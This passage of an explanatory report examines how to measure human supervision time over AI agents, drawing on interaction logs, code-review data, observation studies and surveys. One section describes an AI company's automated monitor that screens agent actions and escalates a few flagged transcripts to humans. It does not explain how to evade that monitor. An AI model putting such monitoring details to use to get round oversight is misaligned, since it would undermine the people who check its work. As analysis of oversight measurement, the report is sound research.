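Employees may have intervened less often without spending less time on it. Interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so the total time would stay the same if the average intervention became 64% longer. That could easily happen, because the first interventions to disappear are likely to be trivial ones, such as telling the agent which folder a file is in, while those that remain are decisions that need thought. The count also doesn't show whether employees stepped in less because less went wrong or because they noticed less of it. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, although Claude also judged which sessions succeeded.

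Supervisors also give input when the agent asks for it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. A person who answers such a question makes a decision, but may have been away from the screen until it arrived. An intervention count that includes answers would therefore mix people who were watching with people who responded to a notification.

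OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

The figure shows that agents at OpenAI still needed steering on work of this length, but it gives little indication of how much. A task in which the researcher typed "yes, go on" counts the same as one in which she rewrote the plan six times. The figure also excludes failed tasks, some of which may have taken the most human time.

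*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the intervention rate as the closest thing to a measure of understanding that AI companies publish, but points out that it doesn't separate people who understood the code from people who reacted to a failure. A researcher can paste an error message into the chat and ask for a fix without having read any of the code, and the log will still show an intervention. The paper proposes that independent auditors instead pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. This would test understanding directly, though only for the work the auditors pick.

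OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If everyone there had only supervised agents, each hour of agent work could have received, on average, at most about 19 minutes of undivided human time. The real average must be lower, since researchers also go to meetings and think about their own ideas.

People see far less of what agents do when monitoring is company-wide. According to *AI is now building AI*, Raj's press report on figures that Anthropic released in September 2026, around 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. The system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached humans.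 Ten people could handle those cases even if each one took a full day. The 50 cases are not all of the human oversight, because the employees who direct the agents also supervise them. Still, a count of "monitored" actions may be a poor measure of human time, since every action here was monitored, almost entirely by software.

### What does "20 hours per week" count?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) opens by stating that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. This is not necessarily oversight time, because the figure could count hours when a person was typing or reading, hours when a session was open, or hours when either the person or the agent was doing something. Claude Code's own active-time counter uses the last definition.

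The differences are large. In the invented hour from the first section, the supervisor was active for 23 minutes and the agent ran for 30. At the same ratio, 20 hours of combined activity would include fewer than nine hours of supervisor activity. A small group of people who keep several sessions running all day can also raise the average. The figure shows that Claude Code has become a large part of many users' working week, but it shouldn't be used to estimate supervision time when the result depends on how that time is defined.

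The rest of the report, which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, is more useful for understanding how much supervisors have to oversee. A typical session had about four turns. Each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate for ordinary prose, reading the output of one turn would take ten minutes. Code often takes longer to read. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly skimmed, though some supervisors surely read all of the output.

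More expert users received more output per prompt. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task had about five actions and 600 words per prompt, while expert sessions had 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in the work rather than expertise. When Anthropic adjusted for factors such as the kind of task, its value and the user's occupation, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with more than twice as many actions and five times as much output in the raw figures.

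Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. These figures describe reasonably well who proposed what, but they measure oversight less well, because a user who considered all of Claude's execution decisions and agreed with them could look the same in a transcript as one who never read them.

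### Code review at a company with 802 developers

Logs from a single employer can show how checking changes when AI output rises quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and how much.

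The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. This understates the extra work, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
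| With a comment written by a human | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the volume and the percentages are both measured from about the same starting point, human reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests in total as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the typical reviewer still commented on around three a month, but the number she approved without commenting doubled. Among pull requests that a human reviewed, the share with no comment rose from 56% to about 69%.

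Reviewers who approved changes without comment probably read them less carefully than before. They had twice as many changes to check, and larger ones, so reading them all as carefully would have taken much more time. Some silent approvals may instead have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, which would have happened more often if AI tools had made the code cleaner. The researchers found no jump in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which is compatible with this second explanation, but they warn that such measures miss many defects.

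AI-written changes were just as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments after the announcement. Reviewers therefore seem to have reduced their checking of AI-written and other changes alike. By the end of the period the distinction hardly mattered, because the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

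He and colleagues also report that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer in review, after adjusting for their size. They measured elapsed time from the first review or comment by a human other than the author until somebody merged or closed the pull request. This includes nights, weekends and time the author spent making changes, so the result doesn't show that people spent 20% longer reviewing.

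The starting point matters even more, because a reviewer has to read the code before she can post her first review. The log therefore counts her first reading as part of an earlier phase called pickup, along with the hours in which the pull request sat unopened. If she reads for 40 minutes, approves without comment and the author merges the change a minute later, the recorded review time is one minute. It would be most of a day if she had approved after five seconds and the author had merged the change the next morning. The researchers used the measure to find out how long work waits in a queue, and it is good for that, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

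The researchers had to clean the logs carefully to learn even this much. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the entries in the review log and about half of all comments. If the researchers had left these in, bot responses made within seconds could have been mistaken for very fast human reviews.

It is uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI tools and announced a numerical target, both of which probably increased the strain on reviewers. However, Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where output has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line of code.

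### Seconds per decision

In other kinds of work, a log may record each decision separately, so the average time per case is easy to calculate. In 2023, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported how little time doctors at a health insurer spent on each claim they rejected after software had flagged it.

The average time per case limits how many cases a person can have reviewed at length. Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company signs off 1,200 claims in an hour, each with a decision that an AI system proposed. She averages three seconds per claim. Her time per claim will have varied, but if she handled the claims one at a time, she can have spent a full minute on at most 60 of them. If a file takes at least a minute to read, she left at least 95% of the files unread. In general, if the average time is *a* seconds, at most a fraction *a/r* of the cases can have received *r*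 seconds or more.

This is a strong conclusion from a single number, and it requires no guess about what she was thinking.

A log that records three seconds per insurance claim may time only the approval. If the reviewer spent the morning going through the claims in a spreadsheet and then approved them in one batch, the figure would be accurate but would leave out the time spent reviewing. A colleague may also have read the files first and passed on a recommendation. And some decisions don't require reading a file. If the system has flagged a claim as a duplicate, with the same patient, date and procedure as one the insurer has already paid, three seconds may be enough to confirm it.

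A short time doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong, either. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right exactly as often as the AI system. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, 12 of the 1,200 claims will have the wrong outcome, and her approval will have prevented none of these errors. To estimate the actual number of errors, somebody has to decide a sample of the claims again from scratch. The log can show only that she added little or nothing to the accuracy of most decisions, and even that conclusion holds only if nobody had examined the claims earlier.

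The distribution of times is more informative than the average. Of the same 1,200 claims, 100 could have taken 30 seconds each, while the other 1,100 went through in batches during the remaining ten minutes. The reviewer may have had a sensible method for picking out the doubtful claims, or she may have looked only at the expensive ones. A record of which documents she and anyone assisting her opened would show which files she can't have read.

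## How do observers and screen recordings measure supervision?

An observer can see much of what an interaction log leaves out, such as a supervisor reading in silence or asking a colleague for advice. Researchers measure the time spent on such activities in two ways. In continuous observation, they follow a person through a period of work and note when each activity starts and ends. In work sampling, they note what the person is doing only at randomly chosen moments. If a supervisor is reading an agent's output at 30 of 100 random moments, she probably spends about 30% of her time on it.

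Continuous observation records the order and length of activities, so a researcher can distinguish one ten-minute reading from forty 15-second glances. Work sampling shows only the share of time spent on each activity, but each observation takes seconds, so one observer can cover a whole office. The observation times have to be random, because if an agent finishes a turn roughly every ten minutes and the observer also looks every ten minutes, he may find the supervisor reading every time or never.

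### How many observations are enough?

The number of observations that work sampling needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the expected share of time, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the invented hour from the first section, the supervisor was active for 24 of the 60 minutes if the glances count, which is 40%. For a margin of five percentage points,

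n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 369.

With 369 observations, the estimate would fall between 35% and 45% about 95% of the time. Halving the margin would take four times as many observations. Making all 369 in a single hour would mean one every ten seconds, so the observer might as well watch continuously. At six an hour, they would cover about 62 hours of work.

The formula treats each observation as an independent draw from the work under study. A hundred observations of one person on one afternoon describe that afternoon well but reveal little about her colleagues' work. A study of a whole department therefore has to spread its observations over many people and days, and it usually needs more observations than the formula gives.

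Brief activities are easy to miss. The four glances added up to one minute, or 1.7% of the hour, so about six of the 369 observations would fall during a glance. The margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the share itself.

### Choosing categories and training coders

Researchers need a list of activities before they start watching. If the shares of time are to add up to 100%, every moment has to fit exactly one category. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) used 14 such categories to code screen recordings of ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot as a coding agent on unfamiliar software. There are separate categories for watching the agent work, reading its reply and inspecting its changes before accepting them. A study with a single category for "using AI" couldn't separate these activities from one another or from writing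 prompts.

Categories work best when they describe something an observer can see. Qiao and colleagues record how long a developer views source code, but they don't count that time as checking because the recording doesn't show why she was looking. She may have been inspecting the agent's edit or working out what to ask for next. The total time spent on checking therefore remains uncertain.

The coders then practise on the same material, compare their results and rewrite any definitions that caused disagreement. Two of the researchers did this with some of their recordings and added categories they had missed. They then coded 20% of the video independently to test their agreement and split the rest between them.

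The percentage of cases on which two coders agree is a flattering measure, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect if each coder handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two coders label the same 100 ten-second clips.

| | Coder B: reviewing | Coder B: something else |
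|---|---|---|
| Coder A: reviewing | 30 | 10 |
| Coder A: something else | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 clips, so pₒ is 0.80. Each chose "reviewing" for 40% of the clips, so pₑ is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When an activity is rare, two coders can agree on most clips but still disagree about which ones show it. If each coder sees a glance at the agent in five of 100 clips, but only two of those clips are the same, they agree on 94% of the clips, yet kappa is only 0.37.

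An estimate of total time can still be sound when kappa is mediocre. In the table, both coders put reviewing at 40% even though they disagreed about 20 clips, because their disagreements cancelled out. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the coders are right. If their rules tell them to label every motionless screen as reading, they will both count a supervisor's lunch break as reading.

Qiao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. Alpha measures agreement between coders, even when there are more than two coders or some labels are missing.

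### When a supervisor does two things at once

In the invented hour, the supervisor answers email from minute 4 to minute 16 and occasionally glances at the agent. Most studies record only the dominant activity, so they would count all 12 minutes as email and omit the background monitoring. A researcher can instead let coders add a secondary activity to each moment. This records the monitoring, but the categories then add up to more than an hour, and a careless reader may mistake the 12 minutes of background monitoring for active time.

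Rules for choosing the dominant activity vary. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, Becker and colleagues told labellers to record a stretch as writing code if the developer was writing for more than half of it, and to record reading separately only if it lasted more than about 30 seconds. In the 2022 Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues, typing took precedence, so a programmer who checked a suggestion and then wrote some new code had to label the whole segment as writing. Under either rule, short periods of checking can be counted as writing.

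### Following emergency physicians through a shift

Live observation suits people who move around. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, July 2026), a single observer shadowed 20 physicians at a Los Angeles hospital for one shift each. The 150 hours of observation date from 2019.

The observer carried a tablet and tapped a button whenever the physician changed activity. If a physician used the computer while talking on the phone, the observer judged which task had more of the physician's attention and switched between the two buttons accordingly. The recorded minutes still add up to the length of the shift, but the number of task switches is less reliable because it depends partly on how readily the observer tapped.

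The physicians spent a median of 34.1% of the shift at the computer and 26.9% with patients. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside their rooms, so the researchers counted all the time inside as time with patients. They acknowledge that physicians may have used a computer or a phone in there.

The observation ended when the physician finished seeing patients, so the researchers used the audit log to measure work after the shift. Using the gap rule with an idle threshold of one minute, they found a median of 1.3 more hours of computer work. Adding this to the observed time gave about 30 minutes at the computer for each scheduled hour. Judging by the medians, the observer alone would have missed about a third of the computer time, although some of the late work may have belonged to earlier shifts. People who supervise agents can also work out of an observer's sight, for example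 by approving an agent's request from home in the evening.

Henreid and colleagues note that health researchers often call time-motion studies the gold standard. But with one observer and no test of agreement, we can't know whether another observer would have divided the overlapping tasks the same way.

### The recordings from METR's trial

METR's trial compared how long 16 experienced open-source developers took on real tasks with and without AI. Labellers sorted the activity in 128 of the developers' screen recordings, totalling 143 hours, into 27 categories.

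The labellers had to be competent programmers who had used the agent in Cursor, the code editor most participants used. They watched at up to five times normal speed, noted when each activity began and ended, then labelled it. The instructions allowed timing errors of a few seconds but not of ten or more. METR checked one submission in ten against its own labels and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing. It doesn't report a kappa or any other measure of agreement, which would have been useful in a study with so many categories.

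The analysis of how developers spent their time uses only 74 of the recordings, which total 84 hours. METR removed tasks on which a developer had used AI against the rules, tasks whose recording was broken for more than 10% of its length, and tasks where the developer's reported time differed from the recorded time by more than 20%. It found only three cases of forbidden AI use, so most of the 54 discarded recordings must have been removed for one of the other two reasons.

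The 20% rule helps ensure that a recording covers the whole task and little else, but it probably also removes some of the tasks that matter most for measuring oversight. METR asked developers to report only active time. If a developer left the recording running and did something else while the AI worked, the time he reported would be much shorter than the recording, and METR would discard the task.

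In the 44 remaining recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. That is about six minutes and three minutes of a 68-minute recording, the average length across the 74 recordings. In roughly one in six of the 44, the developer never prompted an AI model. If METR's averages include those recordings, the shares were closer to 11% and 5% in the recordings where developers did use AI.

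The 9% is probably a lower bound on the time spent checking and correcting AI output, because some of that time fell under other labels. Running AI-written code to see whether it worked was labelled as testing. Developers also used AI autocomplete on the vast majority of tasks that allowed AI, and labellers probably recorded time spent reading those suggestions as writing code.

Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI. They may have spent some of this time waiting for the AI. One developer told METR that he was on Twitter while the AI generated code, and the instructions include the label "unrelated" for such activity. Some of the idle time may also have been oversight. The instructions group "thinking" with "unrelated" and "paused" under miscellaneous. If METR kept that grouping when it condensed the 27 categories into eight, it would have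 counted developers as idle while they thought about what the AI had written.

### What a screen recording can't show

METR's labellers were supposed to use "thinking" when the developer was at the computer and "paused" when the developer had stepped away. If nothing on the screen moves, the recording looks the same in both cases. The invented hour has several stretches when the screen is motionless.

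| Minutes | What an observer in the room sees | What a coder sees on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Typing an instruction | Typing an instruction |
| 4–16 | Email; perhaps the glances | Email; the glances only if she switches windows |
| 16–26 | Reading | A motionless screen showing the agent's result |
| 26–27 | Typing a correction | Typing a correction |
| 27–45 | A phone call | The agent's output scrolling past |
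| 45–53 | Reading, then approving | A motionless screen, then an approval |
| 53–60 | Other work | Other work |

The supervisor is active for 23 minutes, or 24 with the glances. A coder who assumes that she has left whenever nothing on the screen moves will count only five minutes, while one who assumes that she is reading whenever the agent's output is on the screen will count 41, because the output stays there during her phone call.

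An observer in the room avoids the worst of these errors but can't tell whether she is concentrating on the result or thinking about the call. Eye trackers can record where she looks, but not how she interprets what she sees.

Silent reading is less of a problem when the computer reads the text aloud. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) describes programmers who use software that speaks the text on the screen, so a recording with sound can reveal much of what they are reviewing. They spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing a coding assistant's responses, more than on any other activity, and 7.5 minutes on prompting. The review time is 19% of the 61 minutes they spent on the tasks, but 31% of the 38 minutes the researchers classed as human programming effort. Both percentages are defensible, so the share of time spent on review means little without the denominator.

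### Letting programmers label their own recordings

The study by Mozannar and colleagues was based on the idea that people in a screen recording can remember, at least for a while, what they were thinking. It examined Copilot as it was in August 2022. That version is now mostly of historical interest, but few studies since have tried as hard to measure what users were thinking.

Each of the 21 programmers worked on a task for up to 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, they watched the recording in short, looping segments and chose one of 12 labels for each. The labels included mental states such as thinking about new code and putting off checking a suggestion. The average task took 12 minutes and the average programmer assigned 149 labels, about one for every five seconds of work.

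When programmers accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds on it before accepting. Including the checking they did afterward raised the average to 15.2 seconds. Even for suggestions that programmers had verified before accepting, later checks raised the average from 4.0 seconds to 7.0. Overall, the participants spent 34.3% of their sessions double-checking and editing Copilot's suggestions.

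That is almost four times the 9% that METR's labellers recorded for reviewing and cleaning, but the gap doesn't show that AI output came to need less checking between 2022 and 2025. Copilot offered a suggestion whenever the programmer stopped typing, so there was nearly always something to check. The participants worked on short exercises that the researchers set, and about half had never used Copilot before. METR's developers worked on their own projects, and the labellers could count only checking visible on the screen.

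Self-labelling has its own weaknesses. Each programmer labelled only their own session, so nobody could measure whether two participants meant the same thing by "thinking". Participants also answered "I don't know" for segments that made up 6.5% of session time, mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers left these segments out.

Asking supervisors to label recordings of their own work would be exhausting with agents. At one label every five seconds, an hour of supervision would need 720 labels, and the supervisor would have to remember what she was thinking an hour earlier. To reduce the effort, researchers could borrow from work sampling, showing her 20 random moments from the recording and asking what she was doing at each.

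### Recordings of people working with newer tools

To assess developers' thinking, Qiao and colleagues interviewed them after the tasks, rather than asking them to label their recordings, and graded how well they could explain the code they had submitted. Performance and understanding matched for eight of the ten developers. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The researchers also sorted the developers into four groups by performance and understanding. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. This may be chance with so few people, but a measure based only on prompts would have made those developers look like the most careful.

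Waiting seems to take up more time with some newer tools. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines vibe coding, in which people build software mainly by describing what they want to an AI tool. The tool was generating output for 119 minutes, a quarter of the recorded time. People spent 61% of those minutes waiting, 20% looking at the preview of their product and 13% on other productive work. They were idle for the rest. Waiting therefore took up about 15% of the recorded time, compared with about 4% in both the Copilot study and METR's trial. The tasks and participants differed too much across the studies for this to show a trend.

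The median episode of waiting lasted eight seconds before the person's attention moved to something else, and the median inspection lasted nine. Labels with a resolution of ten seconds, like METR's, would merge more than half of these episodes with neighbouring ones. People also learned to use the waits, spending 9% of the generation time on productive work in the first half of their waits and 17% in the second half. A study that recorded only someone's first attempts would therefore have overstated how much time they lose.

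### Cost and small samples

Labelling video takes so long that METR covered only 29% of the hours its developers worked. It also labelled shorter recordings first to finish as many as possible, which it warns may bias its estimates. The recordings it labelled averaged 67 minutes, while the average task in the trial took two hours. People may well supervise AI differently on longer tasks.

Work sampling could have avoided that bias. By its formula, estimating a 4% share to within one percentage point requires about 1,475 observations, or about four hours of video if each observation is a ten-second clip. METR could have drawn these clips at random from every recording, long or short. Labellers would have needed to watch a little before and after each clip to understand it, and METR would have lost the information on how long each activity lasted, but the method would still have been a good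 choice for estimating shares of time.

Observers and screen recordings both give imprecise averages when a study has few participants, however much data it collects on each one. The 21 programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues spent an average of 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between people. The 95% margin of error for that average is about six points either way. Treating the study's 3,137 labels as independent in the work-sampling formula would give a margin of 1.5 points, which is about four times too small because the labels all come from the same 21 people. With 100 hours of observation, a researcher will usually get a better estimate of the average by observing 50 people for two hours each than five people for 20 hours each.

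### How observation changes the work

People may work differently when they know they are being watched, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. A supervisor under observation has good reason to read the agent's output carefully and stay off social media while it runs, so observation is likely to overstate how much supervisors normally check.

Research projects can change behaviour in other ways too. The developers in METR's trial knew what it was about, and several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. METR also reviewed their recordings during the trial and occasionally emailed them tips for using Cursor. The tips were reasonable in a study of what AI can do for developers, but they make the recordings a less accurate record of how the developers would have worked outside the trial.

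Asking people to think aloud reveals some of their reasoning, but it can also change the time being measured. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), developers shared their screens on a video call and explained their work to the researcher as if to a new teammate. According to the paper, this may have distracted them and lengthened the tasks, though none reported a significant effect on their performance. Explaining each step to a newcomer also seems likely to make people check more deliberately than they would alone.

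Employers' interests can limit what researchers see. In the same study, one participant allowed only an audio recording because of intellectual property concerns, and some companies kept ownership of the recordings. Much of the work that people delegate to agents is confidential, so the supervisors who agree to share their screens may not be typical.

An employer that already keeps interaction logs can test for observer effects with little extra work, because the logs also cover days without an observer. It could compare how long a supervisor typically takes to approve an agent's work on observed and unobserved days. If she takes 90 seconds when watched and 20 when not, the observer's measurements overstate the time she usually spends.

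## How accurately do people report how long they worked?

Most employers can't afford observers or screen recordings, so they usually ask people how long they worked. The question can take several forms, which surveys often don't distinguish. A duration report can cover a whole piece of work or only the time spent checking the AI system. A question about how long the work would have taken without AI asks for a counterfactual estimate, a judgement about something that didn't happen. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a question of that kind. A worker who says that AI "costs me five hours a week" may mean that she spends five hours correcting it or that her work takes five hours longer than it would without AI.

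### Four ways of asking

The cheapest way to measure working time is to ask people how long they worked over a week or a month. Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) point out in *The overestimated workweek revisited* that the respondent has to decide what counts as work, remember every episode and add up the lengths within a few seconds.

In a time diary, people go through a day in order and say when each activity began and ended. They don't have to add anything up, and the entries can't total more than 24 hours. The American Time Use Survey collects such diaries by telephone, one day per person. Two Belgian studies asked people to carry a diary for seven days and choose from a list of about 160 activities. Only 27% of those approached took part in the first study and 37% in the second. A diary for supervisors would need a separate category for checking AI output.

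People can also write a note after each task, as the developers did in METR's 2025 trial. This leaves them less time to forget, but the notes can miss work on an agent's standing instructions. The form also needs an instruction on whether to include the time when the agent was running.

Finally, a phone or pager can prompt people at random moments to report what they are doing. This is work sampling without an observer, and people don't have to remember how long anything took. Six prompts a day over 20 working days give 120 observations. If a supervisor spends 10% of her time checking AI output, the margin of error on that share is about five percentage points either way, half the share itself. Averaging across a hundred supervisors would give a good estimate, but it would still be too low if they ignored the prompts when concentrating on a difficult review.

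### Recalled working hours

Labour economists have compared people's recall of their working hours with time diaries for decades. Robinson and colleagues concluded that people overestimate their paid working hours by 5–10%. In *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, Frazis and Stewart (2014) found serious errors in the main table of American results behind this conclusion. When they used the table's averages for men, women and everyone to calculate the share of men in each sample, one column gave an impossible result of minus 14%.

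In the reanalysis, the size of the error depended on the question. When the time-use survey asked about "usual" hours, people reported 3.7 more hours a week than the diaries showed. When the monthly labour force survey asked the same question, they reported 2.0 more. When the labour force survey asked about hours actually worked in the previous week, they reported 0.9 fewer hours than diaries from comparable weeks showed.

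In the labour force survey, people report their usual hours, then any time off, then any extra hours, before giving their total for last week. Frazis and Stewart think this sequence substantially reduces bias. Researchers could easily use the same sequence in a survey on AI, asking people how long they usually spend checking output, then how last week differed, then last week's total.

The studies also show that the people who report the longest hours exceed their diaries by the most. Frazis and Stewart explain that random mistakes produce this pattern even if people who work long hours don't exaggerate. Suppose three people all work 40 hours and report 30, 40 and 50. The one who reports 50 has the largest overestimate, although she works no longer than the others. If researchers select a group for its high answers, it will therefore include an unusual number of people who overestimated.

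### Bias and noise

Reports can be biased, meaning that their average is wrong, or noisy, meaning that errors differ from person to person, so that the reports rank people wrongly. The invented figures below show four supervisors' weekly hours of checking.

| Supervisor | True hours | Biased reports | Noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 16 | 6 |
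| Average | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An employer budgeting hours for checking can use the noisy reports, but the biased ones would lead her to budget twice as many hours as she needs. A researcher testing whether people who check longer catch more errors can use the biased reports, because they preserve the ranking, but not the noisy ones, which are uncorrelated with the true hours. A larger sample reduces the effect of noise on the average but does not reduce bias.

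The best evidence on how noisy self-reports are comes from research on phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between self-reported and logged use from 44 studies. The average correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between reports and logs.

Noise of that size can hide real relationships. If the true correlation between checking time and the number of errors caught were 0.5, the correlation with reported time would be only about 0.19 (0.5 × 0.38), assuming people's reporting mistakes were unrelated to how many errors they caught. A researcher would need roughly seven times as many participants to detect the relationship as with accurate times.

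Parry and colleagues also compared average reports with average logged use in 49 cases. Three of the reported averages were within 5% of the logged one, 23 were too high, and 23 were too low. Overall, people reported 21% more use than the logs showed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% under-reporting to 54% over-reporting, so correcting a new survey by a standard percentage would be a mistake. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the logs, because tracking software can count an app running in the background as active use.

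### When people report on part of their day

Clinicians' reports are closer to the problem of oversight time, because researchers often ask them about particular tasks within a working day. In *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative* (Becker, Kempf and colleagues, 2010), a medical student followed ward doctors at a German university hospital for a full day each. Afterwards, 31 of the doctors estimated how long they spent on different tasks.

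| Minutes per day | Observed | Doctors' estimate | Estimate ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole working day | 659 | 644 | 0.98 |
| Documentation | 148 | 226 | 1.5 |
| Talking to patients | 79 | 133 | 1.7 |
| Talking to relatives | 6 | 43 | 7 |

The doctors estimated the length of their day almost exactly but were badly wrong about how they divided it. They knew roughly when they had arrived and left, but not when a conversation in a corridor had started and ended. They were asked about a typical day rather than the one observed, which could explain a large error by one doctor but probably not a sevenfold error in the average. If supervisors are similar, an accurate report of the length of the working day is no evidence that the same person can say how much of it she spent checking AI output.

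*The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* (Tajirian, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) compared clinicians' reports of their time using the health record with the system's log at a Toronto mental health hospital. The clinicians reported a median of eight hours a month of after-hours use, but the log showed 2.37. They also reported 30 minutes per patient, against 16.4 in the log. The log excluded inactive time, so it probably missed some silent reading, but it would have had to miss 70% of the after-hours work for the clinicians' figure to be right. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could compare only the medians, which provides evidence of bias but does not measure noise.

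DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool*, found that clinicians at a Californian children's hospital network reported two to three times as much after-hours EHR use as the log recorded, but that the reported and logged times had a correlation of 0.99. If that held elsewhere, an employer could log a small sample of people, work out the ratio and correct everyone else's reports. But a correlation that high is hard to believe for individual people's estimates, and the rest of the evidence gives little reason to expect it.

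### Why people get it wrong

People seem to estimate their hours from a typical day instead of adding up the time they worked. According to *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002), Americans answer survey questions about their working hours in less than ten seconds, sometimes by giving a standard 35- or 40-hour week. Frazis and Stewart suggest that people asked about their usual hours report their most common week, not their average. Someone who works 40 hours in four weeks out of five and 30 in the other would say 40, although her average is 38.

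Rounding matters most for short activities. A supervisor who does 20 three-minute checks a day and remembers each as "about five minutes" will report 100 minutes when the true total is 60.

People also forget short episodes, which lowers the time they report. Parry and colleagues note that frequent behaviour that is part of daily life is especially hard to recall, and that much phone use consists of very brief interactions. Glances at an agent are also brief, frequent and hard to recall. But forgetting can't be the main problem in the clinicians' reports, because those were too high.

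Housework may be a better comparison for AI oversight than paid work is, because both consist of scattered tasks that people combine with other things. In an American study that Robinson and colleagues describe, men estimated that they did 23 hours of housework a week but recorded 10 in their diaries, and women estimated 32 but recorded 17. Counting housework that people did alongside another activity closed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking about "yesterday" instead of "last week" didn't help either, even though the diary covered that same day, so a shorter recall period doesn't always produce a more accurate answer.

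When researchers ask people to estimate how long they spend on nearly all their activities, the answers tend to add up to more than the 168 hours in a week. People may count the same hour twice if they did two things at once. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, impossible allocations of work time were the most common fault in the data.

People probably also misreport their time partly because they want to look diligent. Robinson and colleagues found that people overestimate religious attendance and volunteering, and underestimate sleep and free time. But the direction of the error depends on what the person has to gain. *Pediatric trainees systematically under-report duty hour violations* compares trainee doctors' reports with logs in the United States, where rules limit their hours. In 37% of 603 training periods, the log showed more violations than the trainee had reported. Similarly,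 people who supervise AI have a reason to report more checking time if their employer demands careful checking, and less if their employer has just announced how much time AI will save.

Even a survey's introduction may affect the hours people report. Frazis and Stewart speculate that people exaggerate their hours in the time-use survey partly because the interviewer introduces it by mentioning the demands of a "fast-paced society". A survey introduced as a study of time wasted on AI mistakes could easily lead people to exaggerate too.

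### Surveys about checking AI output

The table shows weekly hours from three surveys published in 2026, as reported in Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output*, ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* and the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026).

| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | What they counted | Hours a week |
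|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Workday, which sells personnel software | 3,200 employees in North America, Europe and Asia | Clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor output | 1–2 |
| Zapier | Zapier, which sells automation software | Over 1,100 US users of AI at work | Revising, correcting or redoing output | 4.5 |
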